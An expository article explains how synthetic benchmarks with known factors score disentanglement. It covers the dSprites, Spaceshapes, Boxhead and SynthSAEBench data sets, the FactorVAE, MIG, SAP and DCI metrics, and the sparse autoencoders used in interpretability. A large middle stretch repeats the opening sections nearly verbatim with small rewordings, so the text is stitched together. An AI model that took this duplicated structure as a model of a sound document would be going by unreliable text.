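# Synthetic benchmarks with known variable hierarchies for scoring disentanglement

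## What a disentanglement score needs, and what a variable hierarchy is

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers called a representation, and each number in the list is a dimension. The inputs differ in a limited number of ways, called factors. In a set of face photographs, the factors might be head pose, lighting and hairstyle. A representation is disentangled to the degree that each factor has its own part of the list. In an entangled representation, every dimension mixes pose, lighting and hairstyle, so it is hard to learn much from any single dimension.

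Measuring disentanglement on real data is hard because nobody knows the correct list of factors. Researchers therefore build synthetic benchmarks, in which a program draws values for some variables, generates an image, a time series or a vector from them, and records the values as ground truth. Since 2021 several groups have built benchmarks whose variables form a hierarchy, where, for example, some variables exist only when others take certain values. The early benchmarks tested networks that compress small images. By 2026 related benchmarks were testing the tools researchers use to try to decompose large language models.

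The networks in the older work are autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses the input into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the input from that list alone. Training adjusts both to reduce the rebuilding error. Nothing in this procedure makes the individual numbers, or dimensions, meaningful. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2021) point out in *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement* that the dimensions are often hard to interpret even when a simple process produced the data.

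A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds randomness. For each input $x$ the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every dimension, and the decoder receives a random draw $z$ from the resulting bell curves. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the input well. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution for this input lies from a fixed reference distribution, normally a standard Gaussian with independent dimensions. Pulling the code towards that reference also pulls its dimensions towards independence, which may be why plain VAEs can disentangle simple data. The β-VAE multiplies the second term by a number β larger than 1. According to the survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a larger β gives more disentangled representations but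 worse reconstructions. Two later variants, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, put the extra weight only on the statistical dependence between dimensions across the whole data set, which is called total correlation.

### Why a score needs the answer

Without ground truth, people judge disentanglement by eye. They sweep one dimension of a trained autoencoder from low to high while holding the others still, and watch what changes in the decoded images. If only the lighting changes, that is a good sign. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, accept such sweeps as a way to spot failures but not to compare algorithms, because a fair comparison would need a person to examine many sweeps across images, random seeds and stages of training, and the judgement would still be subjective. They add that visual inspection was then the only workable method for data without known factors.

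dSprites is the standard way out. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, wrote a program that draws one white shape on a black 64-by-64 image. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart. It has 6 possible sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical ones. Every combination appears exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. (Colour is formally a sixth factor, but it has only one value.) Matthey and colleagues described the set as a "unit test", in the software sense of a small check that a component does its basic job.

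A score can now compare each image's representation with the recorded values, but only with those values. Suppose a network coded the shape's position as distance and angle from the centre of the image. That would describe every dSprites image perfectly well, but the network would still score badly because dSprites records horizontal and vertical position. A disentanglement score measures agreement with a chosen description of the data, so the case for the benchmark depends on that description being the natural one. Few people would dispute that it is for squares and hearts on a black background.

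dSprites is also flat. Every factor exists in every image, and no factor's value affects the likelihood of another's. The four scores below all grew up on data of this kind.

### Four scores

Kim and Mnih devised what is now called the FactorVAE score to fix a flaw in an earlier score by Higgins and colleagues. The earlier score was the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to tell which factor the experimenter had held constant, and it could reach 100% even when one factor was missing from the representation. Kim and Mnih show a β-VAE that got a perfect score on dSprites with dimensions for the two positions and for size, even though it ignored orientation.

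Their replacement generates a batch of images that share one factor, say size, while everything else varies at random. It computes the representations and divides each dimension by its standard deviation over the full data set, so that a dimension isn't favored for having a naturally small range. It then finds the dimension that varies least within the batch, which will not vary at all if it encodes only size. Each batch yields the index of this dimension and the factor that was held constant. After many batches, a majority vote assigns each dimension to one factor, and the score is the fraction of new batches for which this assignment gives the correct factor. Several dimensions can be assigned to the same factor, so splitting size across two dimensions need not lower the score.

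The other three scores, MIG, SAP and DCI, start from a table with a row for each dimension and a column for each factor. Each cell measures how informative the dimension is about the factor. The scores differ in the measure they use and in how they reduce the table to one number.

For the mutual information gap (MIG), Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, filled the cells with mutual information. Mutual information, in the plain definition of *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019), is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. The uncertainty itself is the entropy $H$, here in bits. For a factor $v_k$, take the dimension with the most information about it, subtract the information in the runner-up, and divide by the factor's entropy. The MIG is the average over all $K$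 factors:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j^{(k)}};v_k) - \max_{j\neq j^{(k)}} I(z_j;v_k)\Big),$$

where $z_{j^{(k)}}$ is the best dimension for factor $k$.

Shape in dSprites has three equally likely values, so its entropy is $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. If the best dimension carries 1.4 bits about shape and the next best carries 0.3, the gap is 1.1 bits, and dividing by the entropy gives a score of about 0.69. If the second dimension also carried 1.4 bits, the score for shape would be zero, even though shape would be no harder to recover from the representation. Chen and colleagues wanted this because a score based only on the best dimension would miss duplication. It would also miss cases where the factors are not aligned with the dimensions, so that several dimensions each hold a fair amount about two or three factors. Dividing by the entropy puts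 factors with 3 values and factors with 40 on the same scale from 0 to 1.

The score also depends on how the mutual information is estimated. Because each dimension is a continuous number, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, sorted its values into 20 bins before counting. They also used the encoder's mean for each input, whereas Chen and colleagues had used the random draw, which includes noise that lowers the mutual information.

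SAP (separated attribute predictability), from *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017), is built the same way but with simpler cells. For a continuous factor, the cell is the $R^2$ of a linear fit that predicts the factor from that one dimension. For a discrete factor, it is the accuracy of a classifier that places thresholds on the dimension. The score is again the best cell minus the second best, averaged over factors. The paper compares SAP with the older Higgins score on dSprites, where the two scores rank some models differently. One of the paper's own models scored 98.7 on the Higgins score and 0.19 on SAP, while a β-VAE with β at 60 scored 95.7 and 0.55.

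DCI consists of three numbers. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, train one predictor per factor on the entire representation and fill the table with the importance $R_{ij}$ of dimension $i$ in predicting factor $j$. They then read the table both by dimension and by factor.

- Disentanglement (D) asks of each dimension whether it matters for one factor only. Turn the dimension's importances into shares that add up to 1, compute their entropy on a scale where an even spread counts as 1, and subtract that from 1. With two factors, a dimension whose importance splits 90 to 10 gets about 0.53. The overall figure is an average that gives little weight to dimensions of little use.
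- Completeness (C) is the same calculation down the columns: does each factor depend on one dimension only?
- Informativeness (I) is the error of the predictors themselves.

Reading in both directions catches a failure that MIG and SAP miss. For example, data might have two independent factors, shape with three values and size with two, and a representation might encode both in one dimension with six values, one for each combination, while the other dimensions carry no information. That dimension holds all 1.58 bits about shape and the full 1 bit about size, so the MIG is a perfect 1. Completeness is also 1, but disentanglement is 0 if the two factors have equal importance for that dimension. MIG and SAP therefore measure something close to completeness. The SAP paper notes that a high SAP score does not rule out one dimension capturing several factors.

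A weakness of DCI is that its scores depend on the choice of predictor. Eastwood and Williams tested four methods on 200,000 rendered images of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour channels. With a linear predictor, the plain VAE scored 0.67 on disentanglement and principal components analysis, a classical linear method, scored 0.29. With random forests, which can capture nonlinear relationships, the scores rose to 0.86 and 0.50. Eastwood and Williams also noted that some factors do not fit into a single dimension. The teapot's rotation is circular, and a network with a Gaussian reference distribution tends to spread a circle over several dimensions, something like a sine and a cosine. This lowers the completeness score of a code that is arguably the right one.

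### What Locatello and colleagues found

By 2018 there were many VAE variants, each presented with a score meant to show that it disentangled better than earlier ones. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) responded with a theorem and a very large experiment in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Much later work, including hierarchical benchmarks, builds on these results.

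The theorem is easiest to see with two factors. Suppose brightness $z_1$ and size $z_2$ are independent standard Gaussians. Then $u_1 = (z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2 = (z_1-z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent standard Gaussians, but each mixes brightness with size. One program could draw $z_1$ and $z_2$ and render the picture, while another draws $u_1$ and $u_2$, converts them to brightness and size, and then renders it. Both produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so a method given only the pictures cannot determine which program made them. Yet a representation that is disentangled with respect to one program's variables is entangled with respect to the other's. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any distribution in which two or more continuous factors are independent, there are infinitely many such re-mixings, with every new variable depending on every old one.

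So no method can guarantee disentanglement for arbitrary data from unlabelled examples alone. Disentanglement is still possible on particular data, if the data have some structure and the method has a built-in preference that matches it. To test whether existing methods had such a preference, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six strengths of the extra penalty, 50 random seeds and seven data sets, four of them versions of dSprites. When they tried to predict the scores from the settings, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which determines the arbitrary numbers from which training starts. Runs with a bad setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than runs with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

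They also found no way to pick the runs that happened to score well without using labels, which is a bigger problem for anyone with real data. Neither reconstruction error nor the training objective consistently tracked the disentanglement scores. They then tried choosing settings on data with known factors and reusing them. Settings picked with one score on one data set did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when tested on the same score and data set with a new seed. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, not much better than chance, when the score was different too. A method that wins on a synthetic benchmark of this type may also do well on data with unknown factors, but the evidence from flat image sets is that its particular settings mostly do not carry over.

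The scores agreed only in part. MIG and DCI disentanglement were closely correlated, as were the FactorVAE score and the Higgins score it was meant to replace, but the strength of agreement varied across data sets. The 2020 version of the study, with over 14,000 models and an eighth data set, traced the differences between the scores to the definition of disentanglement behind each one and the way each one estimates its table.

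Research since then has mostly looked for extra information or assumptions that help identify the right factors. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026), for example, uses information about actions, and still reports MIG for each hidden variable. Ross and Doshi-Velez assumed that the data have a hierarchy, and argued from their experiments that this assumption itself helps a network find the right factors. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) worked on measurement. Their paper, *DCI-ES*, connected the DCI scores to the mathematical theory of when hidden variables can be recovered, and added two more scores: size, and explicitness, which reflects how powerful a predictor must be to use the representation.

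### Three things that go by the name of hierarchy

Kim and Mnih had already acknowledged that their definition of disentanglement allows neither correlations among factors nor hierarchies over them. Correlation is the smaller departure from that definition. For example, the positions of a pendulum and a lamp determine the position and length of a shadow, so the four quantities are far from independent, but all four exist in every picture. "Hierarchy" can mean this kind of dependence or something stronger, and three different meanings are in use.

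In Ross and Doshi-Velez's hierarchies, a variable may exist only under a condition. One of their benchmarks, Spaceshapes, contains images of spaceships, some of which have a jet of varying length. Jet length is undefined, rather than zero or unknown, for a spaceship without a jet or for a moon. They compare this to a form on a screen, where choosing one radio button makes more sliders appear. Their motivating example is diabetes. Patients differ in ways that depend on the type and subtype of the disease, and some of those differences have no counterpart in a healthy person. The flat scores don't account for variables that exist only in some cases. To compute a MIG for jet length, one must assign a value to the images without a jet, and any such value makes jet length partly a second label for the presence of a jet.

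Chen, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) define hierarchy differently in *Boxhead*, as a coarse variable that summarises fine ones. Each image shows a cube bearing a square made up of four smaller squares. Each small square has its own hue, and the overall hue of the large square is the aggregate of the four. Every variable exists in every image, and the two levels describe the same thing at different resolutions. They call the definition of hierarchy ambiguous and note that theirs differs from that of Ross and Doshi-Velez, which has no coarse summary of the whole.

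The remaining meaning comes from research on language models, where a feature is a direction in a network's internal vectors that is active, or fires, when some concept is present. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of a golden retriever, which is a kind of dog, which is a kind of animal. The "dog" feature is the parent of the "golden retriever" feature, and the child can fire only when the parent does. The paper's generator draws a strength for every feature, then sets the child's strength to zero wherever the parent's is zero.

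As with the jet, something appears only under a condition. But the jet's length doesn't make the jet's presence redundant in quite the way that "golden retriever" makes "dog" redundant. Whenever the child fires, the parent does too, and both are directions added into one vector. A network trained to describe the vector with few active units can save one by including the "dog" direction in its unit for "golden retriever". Researchers call this failure feature absorption.

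## What a disentanglement score needs, and what a variable hierarchy is

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. Each number in the list is a dimension. The inputs differ in a limited number of ways, called factors. In a set of face photographs, the factors might be head pose, lighting and hairstyle. A representation is disentangled to the degree that each factor has its own part of the list. In an entangled representation of the photographs, every dimension mixes pose, lighting and hairstyle, so a researcher can learn little from any one dimension.

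Disentanglement is hard to measure on real data because the true factors are unknown. Researchers therefore build synthetic benchmarks, in which a program draws values for some variables, generates an image, a time series or a vector from them, and records the values as ground truth. Since 2021, several groups have built benchmarks whose variables form a hierarchy, so that, for instance, some variables exist only when others take certain values. The early ones tested networks that compress small images. By 2026, related benchmarks were testing tools meant to separate the internal workings of large language models into parts.

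The networks in the older work are autoencoders. In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from that list alone. Training adjusts both to reduce the rebuilding error. This does not force the individual numbers to be meaningful, and Ross and Doshi-Velez (2021) note in *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement* that they are often inscrutable even when a simple process produced the data.

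A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds randomness. For each input $x$ the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every dimension, and the decoder receives a random draw $z$ from the resulting bell curves. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the input well. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution for this input is from a fixed reference distribution, normally a standard Gaussian with independent dimensions. Pulling the code towards that reference also pulls its dimensions towards independence, which may be why plain VAEs disentangle simple data at all. The β-VAE multiplies the second term by a number β larger than 1. According to the survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a larger β gives more disentangled representations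 but worse reconstructions. Two later variants, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, put the extra weight only on the statistical dependence between dimensions across the whole data set, which is called total correlation.

### Why a score needs the answer

Without ground truth, people judge disentanglement by eye. They sweep one latent dimension of a trained autoencoder from low to high while holding the others still, and watch what changes in the decoded images. If only the lighting changes, that is a good sign. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) accept such sweeps as a way to spot failures but not to compare algorithms, because a fair comparison would need a person to examine sweeps for many images, random seeds and stages of training, and the judgement would still be subjective. They add that inspecting sweeps was then the only workable method for data without known factors.

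dSprites is the standard way out. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, wrote a program that draws one white shape in a 64-by-64 image. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart. It has 6 possible sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical ones. Every combination appears exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. (Colour is formally a sixth factor, but it has only one value.) Matthey and colleagues described the set as a "unit test", in the software sense of a small check that a component does its basic job.

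A score can now compare each image's representation with the recorded values, but only with those values. If a network coded the shape's position as distance and angle from the centre of the image, it could describe every dSprites image perfectly well and still score badly, because the program uses horizontal and vertical position. A disentanglement score measures agreement with a chosen description of the data, and it matters only as far as that description is the natural one. For squares and hearts on a plain background, few people would dispute that dSprites uses the natural description.

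dSprites is also flat. Every factor exists in every image, and no factor's value affects the likelihood of another's. The four scores below all grew up on data of this kind.

### Four scores

Kim and Mnih's score, later called the FactorVAE score, fixes a flaw in an earlier score by Higgins and colleagues. The earlier score was the accuracy of a linear classifier that had to identify which factor the experimenter had held constant, and it could reach 100% even when the representation omitted one factor. Kim and Mnih show a β-VAE that did this on dSprites, with shape excluded from the scoring. The model had dimensions for the two positions and for size but ignored orientation.

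Their replacement starts by choosing a factor, such as size, and generating a batch of images that all have the same size while everything else varies at random. It computes the representations and divides each dimension by its standard deviation over the full data set, so that a dimension with a naturally small range has no advantage. Then it finds the dimension that varies least within the batch. If one dimension encodes size and nothing else, it will not vary at all. Each batch therefore pairs the dimension that varied least with the factor that was held constant. After many batches, the method assigns each dimension to the factor it was paired with most often, and the score is the share of fresh batches for which this assignment gives the right factor. Several dimensions can be assigned to the same factor, so a representation that splits size across two dimensions is not necessarily penalized.

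The other three scores, MIG, SAP and DCI, start from a table with a row for each dimension and a column for each factor. Each cell measures how informative that dimension is about that factor. The scores differ in the measure they use and in how they reduce the table to a number.

For the mutual information gap (MIG), Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, filled the cells with mutual information. Mutual information, in the plain definition of *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019), is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. The uncertainty itself is the entropy $H$, here in bits. For a factor $v_k$, take the dimension with the most information about it, subtract the information in the runner-up, and divide by the factor's entropy. The MIG is the average over all $K$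 factors:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j^{(k)}};v_k) - \max_{j\neq j^{(k)}} I(z_j;v_k)\Big),$$

where $z_{j^{(k)}}$ is the best dimension for factor $k$.

Take a factor with three equally likely values, such as shape in dSprites. Its entropy is $\log_2 3$, about 1.585 bits. If the best dimension carries 1.4 bits about shape and the next best carries 0.3, the gap is 1.1 bits, and dividing by the entropy gives a score of about 0.69. If the next best dimension also carried 1.4 bits, the gap and the score for shape would both be zero, even though shape would be no harder to recover from the representation. Chen and colleagues intended this, because a score based only on the best dimension would not penalize duplication, or factors that don't line up with single dimensions, so that each dimension carries a fair amount of information about two or three factors.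 Dividing by the entropy puts factors with 3 values and factors with 40 on the same scale from 0 to 1.

The score also depends on how it is estimated. Because each dimension is a continuous number, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) sorted each dimension's values into 20 bins before counting. It also used the encoder's mean for each input, where the original MIG used the random draw.

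SAP (separated attribute predictability), from *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017), has the same form with simpler cells. For a continuous factor, the cell is the $R^2$ of a straight-line fit that predicts the factor from that dimension. For a discrete factor, it is the accuracy of a classifier that places thresholds on the dimension. The score is again the best cell minus the second best for each factor, averaged over factors. The paper compares SAP with the Higgins score on dSprites, and the two scores rank models differently. One of the paper's models got 98.7 on the Higgins score and 0.19 on SAP, while a β-VAE with β at 60 got 95.7 and 0.55.

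DCI is a set of three numbers. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, train one predictor per factor on the entire representation and fill the table with the importance $R_{ij}$ of dimension $i$ in predicting factor $j$. The rows give disentanglement (D), which is high when each dimension matters for only one factor. To score a dimension, they divide its importances by their sum, compute the entropy of the resulting shares on a scale where an even spread counts as 1, and subtract the result from 1. With two factors, a dimension whose importance splits 90 to 10 scores about 0.53. D is the average of these scores, with little weight on dimensions that are of little use for prediction. The same calculation down the columns gives completeness (C), which is high when each factor depends on a single dimension. Informativeness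 (I) is the predictors' error.

Reading in both directions catches a failure that MIG and SAP miss. Suppose the data has two independent factors, three shapes and two sizes, and one dimension of the representation takes six values, one for each combination of shape and size, while the other dimensions carry no information. That dimension holds all 1.58 bits about shape and the full 1 bit about size. The next-best dimension holds zero bits about either, so MIG is 1 even though a single dimension encodes both factors. Completeness is also 1, but disentanglement is 0. MIG and SAP therefore measure something close to completeness. *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* acknowledges that a high SAP score does not rule out one dimension capturing several factors.

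A weakness of DCI is that its scores depend on the choice of predictor. Eastwood and Williams tested four methods on rendered images of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour channels. With a linear predictor, the plain VAE had a disentanglement score of 0.67 and principal components analysis scored 0.29. With random forests, which can capture nonlinear relationships, the same VAE scored 0.86 and principal components analysis scored 0.50. They also noted that some factors do not fit into a single dimension. The teapot's rotation is circular, and a network with a Gaussian reference distribution tends to spread a circle over several dimensions, much like a sine and a cosine. This lowers the completeness score, even though the code is arguably the right one.

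### The limits of learning without labels

By 2018 there were many VAE variants, each with a score to show that it disentangled better than the last. In response, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) presented a theorem and a very large experiment.

To illustrate the theorem with two factors, let brightness $z_1$ and size $z_2$ be independent standard Gaussians. Define $u_1 = (z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2 = (z_1-z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. These are also independent standard Gaussians, but each mixes brightness with size. A program that draws $u_1$ and $u_2$, converts them back to brightness and size, and renders the picture will produce the same pictures, with the same frequencies, as a program that draws brightness and size directly. No method can determine from the pictures alone which program made them,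 and a representation that is disentangled with respect to one program is entangled with respect to the other. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any distribution in which two or more continuous factors are independent, there are infinitely many such re-mixings in which every new variable depends on every old one.

So no method can guarantee disentanglement for arbitrary data from unlabelled examples alone. A method could still succeed on particular data if it had a built-in preference that matched the data's structure. To test whether existing methods had such a preference, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six strengths of the extra penalty and 50 random seeds on each of seven data sets, four of them versions of dSprites. When they predicted the scores from the settings, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance on average, and method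 and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% was due to the random seed, which determines the arbitrary numbers from which training starts. Because of the seed, runs with worse settings often scored higher than runs with better ones.

They also found no way to identify the lucky runs without labels, which is a bigger problem for anyone with real data. Neither reconstruction error nor the training objective consistently tracked the disentanglement scores. They then tried choosing settings on data with known factors and reusing them elsewhere. Settings chosen with one score on one data set did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when the score and data set stayed the same and only the seed changed. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the score also changed, which is only slightly better than chance. Benchmarks of this type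 therefore call for caution. A method that does best on synthetic data may also do well on data with unknown factors, but on flat image sets its particular settings mostly did not transfer.

The scores agreed only in part. MIG correlated closely with DCI disentanglement, and the FactorVAE score with the Higgins score, but the strength of agreement varied between data sets. The 2020 version of the study, with over 14,000 models and an eighth data set, attributed the differences to how each score defines disentanglement and how it estimates its table.

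One response has been to look for extra information that breaks the tie. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026), for example, uses information about actions. It still reports MIG for each hidden variable, once on the encoder's means and once on the noisy draws, and the score is lower on the draws. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) connected the DCI scores to the mathematical theory of when a method can recover hidden variables. They also added two scores, size and explicitness. Explicitness reflects how powerful a predictor must be to use the representation. Ross and Doshi-Velez assumed that the data have a hierarchy, and reported that this assumption itself helped their networks find the right factors.

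### Three things that go by the name of hierarchy

Kim and Mnih acknowledged that their definition of disentanglement allows neither correlations among factors nor hierarchies over them. Correlation departs less from that definition. For example, a lamp and a swinging pendulum determine the position and length of the pendulum's shadow, so these quantities are strongly dependent, but all of them exist in every picture. With a hierarchy, some factors may exist in only some pictures. The word "hierarchy" has three different meanings in this literature.

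For Ross and Doshi-Velez, a variable may exist only under a condition. One of their benchmarks, Spaceshapes, contains images of spaceships, some of which have a jet. Jet length exists only for ships with a jet; for the others it is undefined, rather than zero, average or unknown. They compare this to an on-screen form in which choosing one radio button makes more sliders appear. Their motivating example is diabetes, where differences among patients probably depend on the type and subtype of the disease, and some may have no counterpart in a healthy person. The flat scores don't account for such conditional variables. Computing a MIG for jet length requires choosing a value for the images without a jet, and any filler value turns jet length partly into a second label for the presence of a jet.

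In *Boxhead*, Chen, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) use "hierarchy" differently, to mean that a coarse variable summarises fine ones. Their images show a cube with a square on it made of four smaller squares. Each small square has its own hue, and the overall hue of the large square is the aggregate of the four. Every variable exists in every image, and the two levels describe the same square at different resolutions. Chen and colleagues call the definition of hierarchy ambiguous, and note that theirs differs from the one behind Spaceshapes, which has no coarse summary of the whole.

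The remaining meaning of "hierarchy" comes from research on language models, where a feature is a direction in a network's internal vectors that fires (becomes active) when some concept is present. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of a golden retriever, which is a kind of dog, which is a kind of animal. The "dog" feature is the parent and "golden retriever" the child, and the child can fire only when the parent does. The generator enforces this by drawing the strength of every feature, then setting the child's strength to zero wherever the parent's is zero.

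This resembles the jet, since in both cases something appears only under a condition. But the parent of jet length is a discrete choice that determines which other numbers have meaning, whereas "dog" and "golden retriever" are both directions, each with a strength, and the generator adds them into the same vector. Since "golden retriever" is never active without "dog", a method that describes the vector with as few active units as possible can use one fewer by folding "dog" into its unit for "golden retriever". This failure is called feature absorption.

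### Two places for the truth

In dSprites, Spaceshapes and Boxhead, the program that generates the images defines the true factors. A network then learns from the images, and the score evaluates the representation it learns. A low score may mean that the method lacks the right built-in preference, that the seed was unlucky, or that the network stored a factor in a form the score cannot register, such as a circle. The alternative is to skip the network and put the true factors directly into vectors like those it would produce, which is how researchers test sparse autoencoders.

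A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in an activation vector, which is the list of numbers at one layer of a trained network as it processes one input. Two ideas motivate SAEs. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network stores each concept, or feature, as a direction, so an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present. In superposition, a network stores more features than the vector has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. For example, three features could have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only the first feature fires, with strength 1, the vector also has a component of −0.5 along each of the other two directions. If all three fire equally, they cancel to zero, the same vector as when none fires. Recovering the features from such a vector is possible only if few of them fire at a time.

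The SAE rewrites the activation vector $a$ in two steps:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The entries of $f$ are the latents. Each latent has a direction, which is a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero, so the reconstruction $\hat a$ is a weighted sum of a few directions. An ordinary autoencoder limits the number of latents, whereas an SAE usually has more latents than the input vector has dimensions and limits how many are active at once. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most latents inactive, either by penalizing latent activity or by keeping only the few strongest latents.

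Two numbers describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active per example. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the input, so an SAE whose error is a tenth of the variance has an explained variance of 0.9. Neither number measures whether the directions are the right ones, because neither calculation uses information about what went into the vector.

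Synthetic activations provide that knowledge. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fix a dictionary of directions $d_i$, draw a strength $c_i$ for each feature, with most strengths zero, and compute $a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$, where $b$ is a constant offset. Anyone can then compare the SAE's latents with the true directions and firing record, and the SAE's L0 with that of the features. If the SAE fails, the cause can't be a network that learned the wrong thing, because no network produced the activations. However, the benchmark assumes that the linear representation hypothesis holds. They therefore present it as a lower bound, since an SAE design that fails when its own assumptions are true is unlikely to work on a real language model. Passing is weaker evidence, because real activations may not have this structure.

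Some experiments fall between the two. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, ran them through two existing language models, and trained SAEs on the activations. They knew what each sentence contained but not which directions, if any, the language models used for it. On the extended DCI scores, the SAEs did well in disentanglement and badly in completeness. Most latents responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents, and a predictor generally stopped improving after about ten. When the researchers changed the top latent for one concept, several unrelated concepts often changed too, so the high disentanglement scores had not predicted which latents would give selective control.

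## Spaceshapes, images in which some variables exist only for some shapes

Ross and Doshi-Velez extended dSprites to make Spaceshapes, in which different images can have different variables. Each image is still binary, 64 by 64 pixels, with one shape at a horizontal position x and a vertical position y. The shape is a moon, a star or a ship. Moons have a phase, which runs from a full disc to a thin crescent. Stars have a shine, which sets how sharply their four points stand out. Ships have an angle and may also have a jet, and only ships with a jet have a jet length.

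As a tree, this has x, y and the choice of shape at the root. Each of the three shapes leads to a branch with one more continuous variable. The ship's branch contains a further choice, jet or no jet. The "no jet" option leads to nothing, and the "jet" option leads to the length. An image therefore needs three or four continuous numbers, depending on its path down the tree:

| Image | Active continuous variables | Count | Share of images |
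|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | x, y, phase | 3 | 1/3 |
| Star | x, y, shine | 3 | 1/3 |
| Ship without a jet | x, y, angle | 3 | 1/6 |
| Ship with a jet | x, y, angle, jet length | 4 | 1/6 |

The generator script, *spaceshapes.py*, makes 20,000 moons, 20,000 stars and 20,000 ships, and half of the ships have a jet. This gives 60,000 images, although the paper lists the size of its data sets as 100,000. Spaceshapes is a random sample, unlike dSprites, which includes every combination of its variables' values. The script samples each active variable uniformly between 0 and 1 and converts it into a drawing instruction.

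The angle runs from −45 to 45 degrees, so it never wraps around, and a single dimension can represent it without the problem that the rotating teapot caused for DCI. Jet length runs from about 4 to about 11 pixels in the final image, so a ship with the shortest jet still looks different from a ship without one. If the range started at zero, "no jet" would be the bottom of the length scale, and a network could encode the jet without a discrete variable for whether it exists.

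The script also records 0 for variables that don't exist, but 0 is a valid value for variables that do. For a ship with a jet, a recorded jet length of 0 means the shortest jet. Anyone scoring a representation against the jet-length column therefore has to read the jet label first to tell whether a 0 means the shortest jet or no jet.

### Groups, paths and active sets

Spaceshapes is one instance of a general framework in which Ross and Doshi-Velez define a variable hierarchy as a tree of groups. Each group has zero or more continuous variables and at most one categorical variable. Each value of the categorical variable leads to a child group, which may be empty. Every example follows one path from the root, and the variables on that path are active for it.

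For a variable $V$, $\mathrm{on}(V)$ denotes the set of examples on which $V$ is active. In the generated data, $\mathrm{on}(x)$ is all 60,000 images, $\mathrm{on}(\text{angle})$ is the 20,000 ships, and $\mathrm{on}(\text{jet length})$ is 10,000 of those ships. The sets shrink further down the hierarchy, and a score for jet length can use only those 10,000 images. The notation also applies to a learned representation, whose dimensions can be active for some inputs and masked for others.

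The tree of variables in Spaceshapes can be pictured as an on-screen control panel that always shows sliders for x and y and three radio buttons for the shape. Clicking "moon" adds a phase slider. Clicking "ship" adds an angle slider and two more radio buttons, and choosing "jet" adds another slider. The third shape also has its own slider. A flat version of the panel would always show all six sliders, and two or three of them would have no effect on the image.

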